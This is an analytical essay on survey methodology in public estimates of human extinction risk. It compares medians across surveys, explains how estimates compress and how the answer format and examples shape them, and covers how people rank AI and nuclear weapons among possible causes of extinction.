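Three surveys, conducted in different years with different samples, found a median estimate of 5% for the probability of human extinction over roughly a century. One is the survey of graduates. Another was conducted in July 2018 by a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who questioned 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, by Coleman and colleagues, reports the third, in which the 5% was the American median for this century.

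The 2018 survey shows the whole spread of answers. Respondents filled in a percentage in a sentence about human extinction in the next 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three periods presented in random order. The sentence said that humans would either "go extinct" or "be wiped out", and the choice of wording made no significant difference.

The median estimates were 1% over 50 years, 5% over a century and 20% over five centuries. A constant risk of 5% per century would add up to about 23% over five centuries, close to the 20% median, but it would imply 2.5% over 50 years, which is higher than the 1% median. Each person answered all three questions, so some of the consistency may come from people adjusting their second and third answers to fit the first.

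The means were much higher, at 8%, 16% and 29%, because a minority gave very large numbers. For the next 100 years, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, 20% put it at zero and 12% put it at 1%. Only 4% gave an answer between zero and 1%, so people who think extinction very unlikely hardly ever use fractions of a percent. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters about nuclear weapons would have to type 0.074, which most people would round to 0 or 1.

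Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The median was 80 for the 50-year estimate and 65 for the 100-year estimate. But 49 respondents volunteered in a comment box that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Respondents' confidence may mean only that they felt sure extinction was unlikely and saw no important difference between 1% and one in a million.

A paper by Coleman and colleagues, titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity* in its accepted manuscript, provides indirect evidence of how literally to take the 5%. It reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the US and China. The researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% among the Americans and 40% among the Chinese participants. Of the Americans, 71.4% gave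 a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk.

Taken literally, a 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Someone who believed that figure but would put the risk first only if it reached 30% would be either very sure that other problems are worse or not thinking in expected losses. Both are possible, and many thoughtful people reject such arithmetic. A simpler reading is that "5%" meant "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out" and "30%" meant "a serious possibility". Coleman and colleagues found that reasoned arguments hardly changed people's priorities, which fits either reading.

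Respondents to the fourth survey were the most pessimistic. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2013. Of these, 24% put the risk of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, nearly twice the share in the 2018 survey. For a milder outcome, the end of "our way of life", 54% put the risk at 50% or more, so the median estimate was at least 50%.

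Part of the gap must come from the answer scale. Randle and Eckersley's respondents chose from a list of odds with verbal labels. The lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so nobody could answer less than 1%. The label for 2 in 10 was "Slight possibility", so a person who chose that option for its wording was counted as giving extinction a 20% chance.

Answers also differed by country. Eckersley (2015) writes that 30% of the Americans rated the risk of humans being wiped out as high, and that 47% said the same of humanity facing a final conflict between good and evil. He connects this with Christian fundamentalism and its belief in a coming apocalypse. Some of the 30% may have been thinking more of the Book of Revelation than of the hazards that specialists study, and answers to a general question about extinction don't show which.

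### How the AI median can be 2% or 15%

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults to estimate the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a median of 15% and a mean of 26%.

The 15% estimate for extinction from AI is three times the 5% that other samples gave for extinction from all causes combined. Extinction from AI cannot be more probable than extinction overall, so no single group with coherent views could have given both figures.

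The distribution of answers explains much of why medians can differ so widely. In all these surveys, a large group gives answers at or near zero, and the other answers are spread over a long range, up to 50% and beyond. When the near-zero group makes up almost half the sample, the median falls at the group's edge, so a modest change in the group's size can move the median a long way.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that out of 100 people, 44 answer 1% or less, and 14 each answer 2%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The median is 2%. If 12 of the 44 switch to the higher answers, three to each, the median rises to 15%, while the mean rises only from about 14% to about 17%.

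The same thing has happened with real respondents. In 2017 the researcher Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years, with a list of 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people each answered an identically worded question, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. The medians differed by a factor of 100,000, although the two groups probably held much the same mixture of opinions. The means across all the surveys stayed between 11% and 18%.

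In the 2022 survey, the graduates' median for extinction by 2030 was reportedly 0.001% from AI and 1% from nuclear weapons, but by 2050 both medians were 1%. The near-zero group also helps explain this pattern. The 0.001% may be a copying error, however, because Hadshar's tables of the AI forecasts have no row for the public, and 0.001% is also the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction by 2030.

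But the figure is believable. In the 2018 survey, a third of respondents answered zero for extinction from any cause within 50 years. Close to half of the people asked in 2022 about one novel cause within eight years might well have answered zero too. The median respondent would then have been one of the few who wrote a tiny fraction.

If the figure is right, it may mean that about half of the graduates dismissed the AI risk in that period, while about two-fifths dismissed the nuclear one. It does not show that they thought nuclear extinction a thousand times likelier than AI extinction. Still, their estimates for the two hazards differed for 2030 and came together by 2050, which would not have happened if they had written the same small number for every hazard. The specialists' forecasts followed a similar pattern. Between 2030 and 2100 the superforecasters' median rose 3,800-fold for AI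 and 74-fold for nuclear weapons, and the experts' medians rose 150-fold and about 27-fold. The graduates seem to have understood that AI was a later danger, which is slight evidence that they weighed the hazards separately.

Several differences between the surveys could have shrunk the near-zero group in Rethink Priorities' sample. The 2022 respondents all had degrees, while Rethink Priorities was estimating the views of American adults in general. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' survey also asked people about that statement. Any respondents who read it before giving a percentage had just learned that serious people considered extinction from AI possible, which could have made them less likely to answer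 zero.

The questions also differed. The graduates gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and someone who has just written 0% and 1% for the earlier years will probably not write 15% for 2100. Rethink Priorities asked only about 2100. Its respondents also did not estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons or from all causes on the same scale, and people may give a higher figure for a hazard considered alone than for the same hazard in a list.

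These explanations are hard to tell apart, because no pollster has asked comparable samples the same version of the question before and after 2023. Rethink Priorities' results suggest that the format matters a good deal. In its previous survey, which used a verbal scale, 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely", and 46% said the same of the next 50 years. It seems unlikely that, within months, the same population came to hold a considered view that the risk was 15% over 77 years. More probably, many people use "not at all likely" for risks of up to several percent, or enter larger numbers in a blank percentage box than they would defend.

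Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the most common answer in the American survey was about 1%, close to the graduates' median from the year before. The two samples may have differed about AI much less than 2% and 15% suggest, and mainly in how many people chose a number above the bottom of the scale.

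## Why the rarest events are overestimated most

On seven nuclear questions in the 2022 survey, the graduates' medians ran from 1% to 10%, a tenfold range, while the superforecasters' ran from 0.001% to 4%, a 4,000-fold range. This compression of the graduates' estimates makes the gap between the two groups depend on the question. They nearly agreed about the most likely events but differed by a factor of 1,000 on the least likely one. Psychologists found the same pattern in the 1970s in estimates of deaths from ordinary causes, which can be checked against official records.

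### Botulism and heart disease

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well people in Eugene, Oregon, knew the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, they gave each of 74 people one true figure as a guide. They told 40 people that 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and the other 34 that 1,000 died by electrocution. Each person estimated the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes. The researchers excluded four people who gave implausible answers and averaged the remaining estimates with the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few huge numbers.

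| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by the group told about motor accidents | Estimate by the group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

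The first group's estimate for botulism was about 190 times too high, and its estimate for heart disease was 28 times too low. Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but by the group's estimates it killed only 68 times as many. This group generally overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the others. The second group's estimates shifted from too high to too low at around 250 deaths a year. The guide figure also affected the estimates, since the group that had started from 50,000 gave higher ones for 34 of the 41 causes.

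In another experiment, researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and how many times more. The researchers considered the League members among the best-informed people in town. Only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined. For a cause 1,000 times as common as another, the line fitted to the students' answers gives a ratio of about 70, and the line for the League members gives about 260.

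Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether people are reluctant to write very large or very small numbers by giving other students the same task with the frequencies of English words and of occupations. The students' ratios for words rose in step with the true ratios, and their ratios for occupations rose only slightly too slowly, so students could use large numbers when they had a basis for them. The researchers suggested that exposure made the difference, since people read thousands of words a day, see fewer examples of each occupation, and have still less contact with death.

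The same reasoning applies more strongly to extinction, which nobody has experienced. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases might be even stronger for hazards without adequate statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste disposal.

### Vivid deaths or a pull toward the middle

Compression explains only part of the errors. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, yet the first group put tornado deaths more than five times higher than lightning deaths. Relative to the general curve, both groups overestimated floods, tornadoes and accidents and underestimated diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. These deviations had a correlation of 0.91 between the two groups, so they were not random noise. Lichtenstein and colleagues called the compression the primary bias and the deviations the secondary bias.

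The researchers favoured the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as the explanation for the secondary bias. Over 184 days, the local newspaper had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. The researchers warned 30 students about publicity and memorable cases before they judged pairs, but these students did no better than 22 who had received no warning.

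Early researchers considered two explanations for the flattening of estimates. People may start from a middling number and adjust it too little, or they may recall about as many examples of a rare cause as of a common one. Later researchers have argued over how much of such errors needs a topic-specific explanation. They have mostly used estimates of the size of social groups, where people also overestimate small numbers.

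Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of it does not. In their model, a person who is unsure of a proportion mixes what she has perceived with what she considers a typical value, and relies more on the typical value the less sure she is. She does the mixing on a scale of log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log odds are the logarithm of that number. In symbols, with w for the weight that she gives to her perception:

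log odds of the answer = w × log odds of the perception + (1 − w) × log odds of the typical value

Suppose someone correctly perceives that a group makes up 1% of the population, but regards 50% as typical and gives the two figures equal weight. The natural log odds are about −4.6 for 1% and 0 for 50%. Halfway between them is −2.3, which corresponds to an estimate of 9%. For a group that makes up 0.01% of the population, the same steps give 1%. The hundredfold difference between the groups shrinks to a ninefold one, even without fear or misleading news coverage.

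Landy and colleagues applied the model to two large surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated how many of every 100 compatriots belonged to groups such as immigrants, Muslims, Christians and the unemployed. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share born abroad. Allowing for the pull toward a typical value cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second. The model also suggested a different explanation for the overestimates of immigration, which commentators had blamed on xenophobia or the media. People in all 14 countries had overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases eightfold, but most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for any group of that size.

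The data in the first survey were national averages, so they can't show whether individuals reason as the model describes. Landy and colleagues also accept that biases about particular topics probably exist and that other models would reproduce the same pattern.

Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply to a later paper by the same group and argue that vividness plays a role. They had shown participants sets of faces of which 45% were Black, and the participants estimated the share at more than 50%. A pull toward the typical size of a minority can't explain an estimate above 50%, because a minority is at most 50%. When the true share was 25%, participants also overestimated the share of Black faces much more than that of White faces. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that rare, conspicuous things stand out in perception and memory before anyone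 asks for an estimate, but they think this effect and the pull toward a typical size probably both contribute.

If the pull toward a typical value fully explains the public's errors in extinction surveys, estimates for all hazards should lie on one shallow curve when plotted against their benchmarks, and a hazard's benchmark should be enough to predict its estimate. If vividness also matters, frightening hazards should lie above that curve, as tornadoes did in Oregon. An AI estimate raised by special dread should therefore lie above the curve fitted to the other hazards.

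### A line through seven nuclear answers

The 2022 survey allows a crude version of this test. The calculation is only an illustration based on the survey's medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not fit such a curve itself. The curve sets the public's median equal to a × pᵇ, where p is the superforecasters' median in percent. The exponent b measures compression. If b were 1, the public would exaggerate every risk by the same factor, and if b were 0, it would give the same answer to every question.

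Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log(public) = log a + b × log p. The table lists the seven pairs, their base-10 logarithms and, in the last column, the values on the fitted line.

| Nuclear question | Experts | Superforecasters (p) | Public | log p | log public | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon kills over 1,000 by 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 7% | 0.602 | 0.845 | 7.5% |
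| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 10% | 0.602 | 1.000 | 7.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% | 6% | 0.262 | 0.778 | 6.0% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 4% | −0.301 | 0.602 | 4.2% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2% | −1.131 | 0.301 | 2.4% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.12% | 0.01% | 1% | −2.000 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.001% | 1% | −3.000 | 0 | 0.7% |

The usual least-squares method, which makes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible, takes four steps.

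1. The mean of log p is −0.709, and the mean of log public is 0.504.
2. For each question, multiply the distance of log p from its mean by the distance of log public from its mean. The seven products add up to 3.295.
3. Square the seven distances of log p from its mean and add them up, which gives 11.641. The exponent b is 3.295 ÷ 11.641 = 0.283.
4. The line passes through the two means, so log a = 0.504 + 0.283 × 0.709 = 0.705, and a is about 5.1.

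The fitted line is public = 5.1 × p^0.28, so when the superforecasters' figure falls by a factor of ten, the public's falls by a factor of only 1.9. The students' exponent for causes of death in 1978 was about 0.57 and the League members' was 0.70, so on this rough comparison answers about nuclear risk are much more compressed than answers about ordinary deaths. The model of Landy and colleagues would predict this, because people know less about nuclear war than about how their neighbours die. For small probabilities their formula is almost a power law whose exponent is the weight on perception. The typical value would then be about 10%, where the line gives the public and the superforecasters the same answer.

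### The AI estimate against the line

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which has a base-10 logarithm of −0.420. Since −0.420 × 0.283 + 0.705 = 0.586, the graduates' median should have been about 3.9% if they had treated AI as they treated nuclear weapons, but it was 2%.

Repeating the calculation with the domain experts' medians instead of the superforecasters' gives public = 3.6 × p^0.42. The exponent is higher because the experts' answers vary less, spanning a factor of 400 across the seven questions. For the AI experts' median of 3%, the formula predicts a public estimate of 5.6%, almost three times the graduates' actual estimate. On both benchmarks, the graduates' AI estimate was lower than expected from their nuclear answers, so the survey shows no sign of a special fear of AI.

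The 2% isn't good evidence that they were unusually calm about AI. A standard 95% prediction interval around the 3.9% runs from 1.9% to 7.9%, which just includes the 2%. The interval around the experts' 5.6% runs from 2.5% to 13%, which excludes it. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the seven points as independent, which they aren't.

Other questions in the survey can be used to check the line. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters gave 1%, from which the line predicts 5.1% for the graduates, who gave 5%. But the seven pairs leave out a question on whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. The superforecasters gave that 1.5% and the graduates 2%, while the line predicts 5.7%. This is a worse miss than the one for AI, even though the line was fitted to nuclear questions. Adding the question to the fit lowers the line's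 figure for AI to 3.3%.

### How much seven points can support

All seven points concern nuclear weapons, and the public figures come from nearly the same 480 people. Six of the points are answers to two questions, each asked for three dates, and a respondent who has just written 1% for 2030 will choose her figure for 2050 with that in mind. The seven points are therefore much weaker evidence for the fit than seven separate hazards would be. The AI prediction also assumes that the same line holds beyond nuclear weapons, which the fit can't show.

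Two of the seven medians are exactly 1%. People rarely type fractions of a percent, so these medians may stand for a range of opinions well below 1%. If both were 0.5%, the exponent would rise from 0.28 to 0.38. Part of the measured compression may therefore come from how people fill in a percentage box. Compression also depends on the response format, so the exponent could be very different with another format.

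The line also mixes catastrophe with extinction. Its high points are all catastrophes or the use of a single weapon, its low points are all extinction, and AI extinction falls between them. A line through only the three extinction questions gives 2.3% for AI with the superforecasters as the benchmark and 2.5% with the experts. Both are close to the observed 2%, so the shortfall in the AI estimate nearly disappears. But with the superforecasters as the benchmark, this line gives only 2.6% for extinction from any cause, about half the graduates' 5%. Neither line fits both the AI and any-cause estimates, and three points are too few to tell which line is more reliable.

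Finally, the 1978 researchers could compare estimates with death records, but the benchmarks here are also estimates. If the superforecasters' 0.001% for nuclear extinction by 2030 is too low, the public's estimates look more compressed than they are, because the benchmarks are spread too widely. Even if that figure is right, random errors in the benchmarks flatten a fitted line by scattering the points horizontally.

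### What a large inflation ratio means

Even a rough line shows why inflation ratios are misleading. For a benchmark of p%, the public's figure on the line is 5.1 × p^−0.72 times the benchmark, so the ratio grows as the benchmark shrinks. The ratio is about 2 at a benchmark of 4%, 10 at 0.38%, 33 at 0.074% and 700 at 0.001%. If the line still held at 0.0001%, the lowest benchmark for asteroids, the ratio would be about 3,700. A survey could therefore find that people overestimate asteroid risk by a factor of thousands even if they feared asteroids no more than anything else.

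The graduates' answers on nuclear extinction confirm this. The ratio of their estimate to the superforecasters' was 37 times as high for 2030 as for 2100, and their dread of nuclear weapons would not have differed that much between the two dates.

The same effect appears in estimates of social groups. According to YouGov, Americans estimate that 21% of people are transgender, when the true share is about 0.6%, and that 30% are gay or lesbian, when it is about 3%. The estimate is 35 times the true share for transgender people and 10 times for gay and lesbian people, but these ratios differ mostly because the true shares do. The estimates themselves differ by less than a third, so the larger ratio doesn't necessarily reflect a much stronger misconception about transgender people.

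Compression can also account for most of the difference between the graduates' ratios for nuclear extinction and AI extinction by 2100. The nuclear ratio was about five times the AI one, and the line alone gives a factor of about three. The choice of questions can change the result by much more than the remaining factor of 1.6.

Compression also makes it hard to correct the public's figures. Inverting the line turns a public answer of 2% into a superforecaster figure of about 0.04%, and an answer of 4% into about 0.43%. A different sample or wording could easily move the public median from 2% to 4%, which would raise the corrected figure more than tenfold.

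A better test of special fear is whether a hazard lies above the line that other hazards follow in the same survey, as tornadoes did in 1978. The 15% median that Rethink Priorities found for AI in 2023 would be about four times the value on the 2022 line. But the 2023 survey had no nuclear question on the same scale. If its respondents would also have put nuclear extinction at 15%, their AI figure would not be evidence of a special fear of AI.

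## How the estimates change when the question asks for odds

The graduates gave their 2022 estimates as percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute later showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

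| Extinction by 2100 | Public, as a percentage | Public, as odds | Size of the fall | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold | 1% (1 in 100) | 6% (1 in 17) |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold | 0.38% (1 in 263) | 3% (1 in 33) |

When the question asked for odds, the median graduate's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million rather than 1 in 20, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI was 1 in 30 million rather than 1 in 50, which is lower by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the lower AI estimate means that AI is less likely to cause human extinction than a given baby is to become US president. In a world of eight billion people, it implies an expected loss of about 270 lives, compared with 160 million for a 2% chance.

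### Why the level depends on the question

When the question asked for odds, the graduates' estimate of the risk from AI fell sharply, by about the same factor as their estimate for extinction in general. If they had held a settled view of the AI risk, they would have given roughly the same probability in either format. The drop supports the premise that people produce their AI estimate in the same way as the others, because most of its size seems to come from the form of the question and little from their beliefs about AI.

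The two falls aren't independent, though. Extinction from AI is part of extinction from any cause, and it made up two-fifths of the total in the graduates' percentage estimates. Anyone who cut their AI estimate drastically would have to cut the total too, unless they greatly raised their estimate for other causes. Nuclear weapons would give a cleaner test, since people can change that estimate without changing the one for AI. But the two medians Karger gave 80,000 Hours for the odds format were for AI and for all causes together.

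The result also undermines the premise that public estimates are too high. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates for extinction from AI and from any cause fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so close that Karger wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists. When the same people answered in odds, their estimates were about 114,000 times lower than the superforecasters' for AI and 150,000 times lower for any cause. The specialists had answered only in percentages, so this comparison mixes formats, but it is enough to show that the claim that the public exaggerates these risks applies to only one kind of questionnaire.

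The argument for discounting the AI figure still holds, because it depends more on the estimates containing little information than on their being too high.

The lower figure is not a correction of the higher one either. The long-run chance of another dinosaur-killing impact is about one in a million per century, more than ten times the graduates' odds for extinction from all causes combined, although the chance for this particular century is probably lower. Even so, anyone who answers 1 in 15 million would have to believe that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, AI and everything else together add almost nothing to a tiny natural risk, and few of the graduates can have meant that.

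### What the median hides

The median fell several hundred thousandfold, but the typical graduate may not have lowered her estimate by that much. At least half of the sample answered 5% or more in the percentage format, and at least half answered 1 in 15 million or less in the odds format, though these may be largely different people. The median would have fallen just as far if everyone who answered 5% or less had moved to 1 in 15 million or below and everyone who answered more had kept the same estimate.

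That is an extreme case, but something similar happened in Greenberg's 2017 surveys, where the median fell from 1% in one sample to 0.00001% in another. The lower figure is 1 in 10 million, which is close to the graduates' answers in odds, even though Greenberg had not switched to asking for "1 in X". But the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more was fairly stable, staying between 11% and 18% across his surveys, according to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*.

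For the follow-up, this suggests that the change of format may have mainly affected people who already thought extinction unlikely. They had to express "unlikely" as a number, and the odds format let them write a far smaller one. The full distribution of answers in odds, or the number of respondents who stayed above 10%, would show whether this is right.

### Examples or odds

The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer, and either could have caused the fall in estimates. Two of the three examples quoted above describe extremely rare events, and a respondent who has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president may start from that number and adjust too little. But the percentage format also draws answers toward the range from 1 to 99. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement expected odds to lower estimates even with very few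 examples, because people know odds from lotteries and percentages from elections. Another reader thought the examples had the stronger influence and offered a small bet on it.

Another difference is that the graduates were answering the question for the second time. Someone who has said 2%, and is then shown a list of rare events and asked again, may reasonably conclude that the researchers thought her number was too big.

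An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of asking for odds. Researchers would randomly assign new respondents to answer in percentages or in odds, with or without the ten examples, and each respondent would answer only once. The table gives the median estimate of AI extinction risk expected under each explanation, assuming that the new respondents resemble the graduates and that answering twice had no effect.

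| Group | Only the examples matter | Only the odds matter | Both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Percentage, ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 39,000 |
| Odds, no examples | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 39,000 |
| Odds, ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

In the last column, each change lowers the estimate by a factor of about 775, since 775 × 775 is roughly 600,000. The institute has data only for the top and bottom rows, where the explanations give the same estimates, so choosing between them would take data for the two middle rows. If both middle groups stayed at 1 in 50, the fall would require both giving examples and asking for odds.

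The reader who offered the bet proposed filling those rows slightly differently. One group would see rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. The other would see common events written as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This design would test both whether seeing examples matters and whether their rarity does.

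In three similar experiments on everyday hazards, psychologists varied the numerical scale, for example "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showed respondents the likelihoods of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing the comparison risks did not weaken this effect. This is evidence against the idea that examples alone explain the differences in estimates, though neither of these scales is a percentage and the hazards were far more familiar than extinction.

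The 1978 study of causes of death also suggests that the examples explain only a small part of the 600,000-fold fall. The fiftyfold difference between its two guide figures only about doubled the typical estimate. But the people in that study knew something about how people die. The graduates had almost nothing to go on except their ten examples, so the examples may have influenced them much more.

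### Shortening the list

In one variation, the institute gave the public a list without the rarest events, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might be using the bottom of the list to say that they think the risk is very low. He was not sure how to treat their answers.

On either reading, the researchers who wrote the list also determined these respondents' answers. If the rarest example is 1 in 10 million, they answer 1 in 10 million, and if it is 1 in 300,000, their estimate is 33 times higher. Karger's "several" could mean a handful of people or a large part of the sample, and only a large part would make the median follow the rarest example.

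Some of the proposed remedies have the same problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes a plan to test a method from research on perception, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as being struck by lightning. A reader of the post, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on), then narrowing it down. His method doesn't require people to know the odds of being struck by lightning. Both methods would probably make answers more careful, but a list of magnitudes also has a lowest option, and people who want to say "as unlikely as possible" will choose it.

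Pinsent also expected people to overestimate more often than they underestimate, saying 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about events that rare. The percentage answers fit his view. But when the graduates answered in odds, their medians were about 0.000007% for all causes and 0.000003% for AI. They readily gave tiny numbers when they could do so by adding zeros to X, so their errors in odds may be mostly too low.

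### Checking formats against known risks

Nobody can determine which format gives more accurate estimates of extinction risk, so researchers can test the formats on rare events with known frequencies and use the better one for those with unknown frequencies.

Karger demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people and moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer of around 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered. The lightning example raised her estimate more than tenfold, so a rare reference event doesn't always lower people's answers. It helped because she could reason about whether stings kill more often than lightning. Comparing AI with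 lightning requires a view of how AI would kill everyone, which the list of examples doesn't supply.

By September 2024 the institute had begun a larger experiment on such questions, led by Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events than others. Karger did not know whether the finding would hold. He also did not know whether reference events would, on average, improve forecasts or merely pull them toward the numbers on the list, though he thought improvement was more likely.

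Even if one format clearly works best for bee stings, which people know a little about, it may not be the best for events that have never happened. According to the institute and Morris, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. An extinction survey has to ask, so some of this distortion may remain in any format.

### Whether the order of the hazards survives

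The ratio between the estimates for AI and for all causes hardly changed. The AI median was 40% of the all-causes median when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. The medians could have differed by many orders of magnitude in odds, since a respondent could have written 1 in 100 for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI. People's sense of how one risk compares with another may therefore be much steadier than the numbers they give for each.

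This only weakly supports the idea that the hazards keep the same order when the question asks for odds. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so anyone answering consistently had to rate it no higher. And if many respondents gave roughly the smallest number on offer for both questions, the medians would be close together even if nobody had compared the risks.

AI and nuclear weapons, which tied at 2%, would make a better test. People rarely use fractions of a percent, so a respondent who thought one hazard five times as likely as the other might still have typed 1% for both. If that caused the tie, asking for odds should separate the estimates and show which hazard people think is more likely. If the graduates thought the two about equally likely, the estimates should stay close. Researchers would need to offer low enough odds, however. On a list that ends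 at 1 in 10 million, someone who thinks AI is ten times as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity may still choose the last entry for both.

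## Where the public ranks AI among causes of extinction

Pollsters have also asked people to compare the hazards directly by rating several causes of extinction on one scale, choosing the most likely from a list, or naming causes unprompted. These questions don't produce probabilities, which is partly an advantage because the probabilities people give depend heavily on the response format.

### What a ranking cancels

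If people inflate every risk tenfold, or compress their estimates into a narrower range, their ranking of the risks doesn't change. Let f(p) be the answer a person gives when her sense of a risk is p. If f rises with p and is the same for every hazard, then f(p₁) exceeds f(p₂) exactly when p₁ exceeds p₂, however distorted the answers are.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, it asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming a cause seems to have raised people's concern. If naming a cause raised concern about equally for all nine, it didn't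 affect their ranking.

But f is probably not the same for every hazard. Ranking hazards removes the effect of compression, but vivid examples can still make people rank a hazard too high. Such examples led people in the 1978 study of causes of death to rank tornadoes above lightning, which killed slightly more people.

Compression makes such reversals easier. The superforecasters' median estimates make AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. On the line fitted to the graduates' nuclear answers, that ratio shrinks to 1.6, so nuclear war would rank above AI if vividness raised the nuclear estimate by more than 60%.

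A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the estimates are. Suppose every respondent puts the chance of extinction at 2.1% from nuclear war, 2% from AI, and less from anything else. They would all pick nuclear war if asked for the single most likely cause, but they would all pick both nuclear war and AI if asked for two. The share of people who pick AI therefore depends heavily on how many causes they can name.

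### AI's place in the polls

In the April 2023 poll, YouGov asked how likely each cause was to end the human race, then how concerned people were about each cause they hadn't called impossible. Its article gives concern figures for all nine causes but likelihood figures for only six. Those six are the three highest, the two lowest and AI, which ranked just above the lowest two. The likelihood figures for the other three must therefore fall between AI's 44% and the third-highest cause's 62%.

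| Cause | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 44% to 62% |
| Climate change | 52% | 44% to 62% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 44% to 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI came fifth on concern but seventh on likelihood, below asteroids. Rethink Priorities (2023) reports the same order in its account of the poll, with AI above alien invasion and infertility but below asteroid impact. The gap between AI and asteroids on likelihood may be small, and the poll's margin of error is about three points.

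The 46% figure seems fairly robust. In a poll of 20,810 adults a few days earlier, YouGov had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter on AI's "profound risks" just before the extinction question. The new poll moved or dropped those questions and listed AI with eight other causes, but the share was the same.

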